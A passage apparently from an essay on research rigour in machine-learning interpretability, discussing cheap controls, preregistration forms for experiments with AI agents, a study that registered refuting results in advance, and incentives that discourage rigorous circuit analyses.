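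The controls often take little computation. Huang's main analysis took 199 seconds on a computer without a graphics processor, and the random comparisons reused effects that the analysis had already measured. Planning every analysis in advance would take more work, but only confirmatory claims need it. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a form on which researchers label each analysis as exploratory or confirmatory and disclose their pilot tests. The form is for studies of how AI agents behave. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of one experiment on whether language models' estimates drift towards a number mentioned earlier, and the results ranged from a strong effect to a strong effect in the opposite direction. Ablations raise the same concern because it is so easy to try another version.

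Exploratory results can still be published under this arrangement, but presenting them as confirmed leads to overconfidence and a higher risk of false positives, according to *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025). *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a model's pretraining, shows that advance registration is practical for experiments on networks. It recorded its predictions and the results that would refute them before the relevant data existed or before anyone had read the data. Two of the seven applicable refuting results occurred, and the study reported both.

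Registration is harder to verify for a public model such as GPT-2 small, because anyone can run the experiment privately before registering it, then get the same result again. New sentences from someone else, or a model the researcher has not yet studied, would be a better test. Incentives are another obstacle. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that few people want to write a paper whose circuit passes stricter tests but looks no more impressive than earlier ones, and that the field should give much more credit for rigour.
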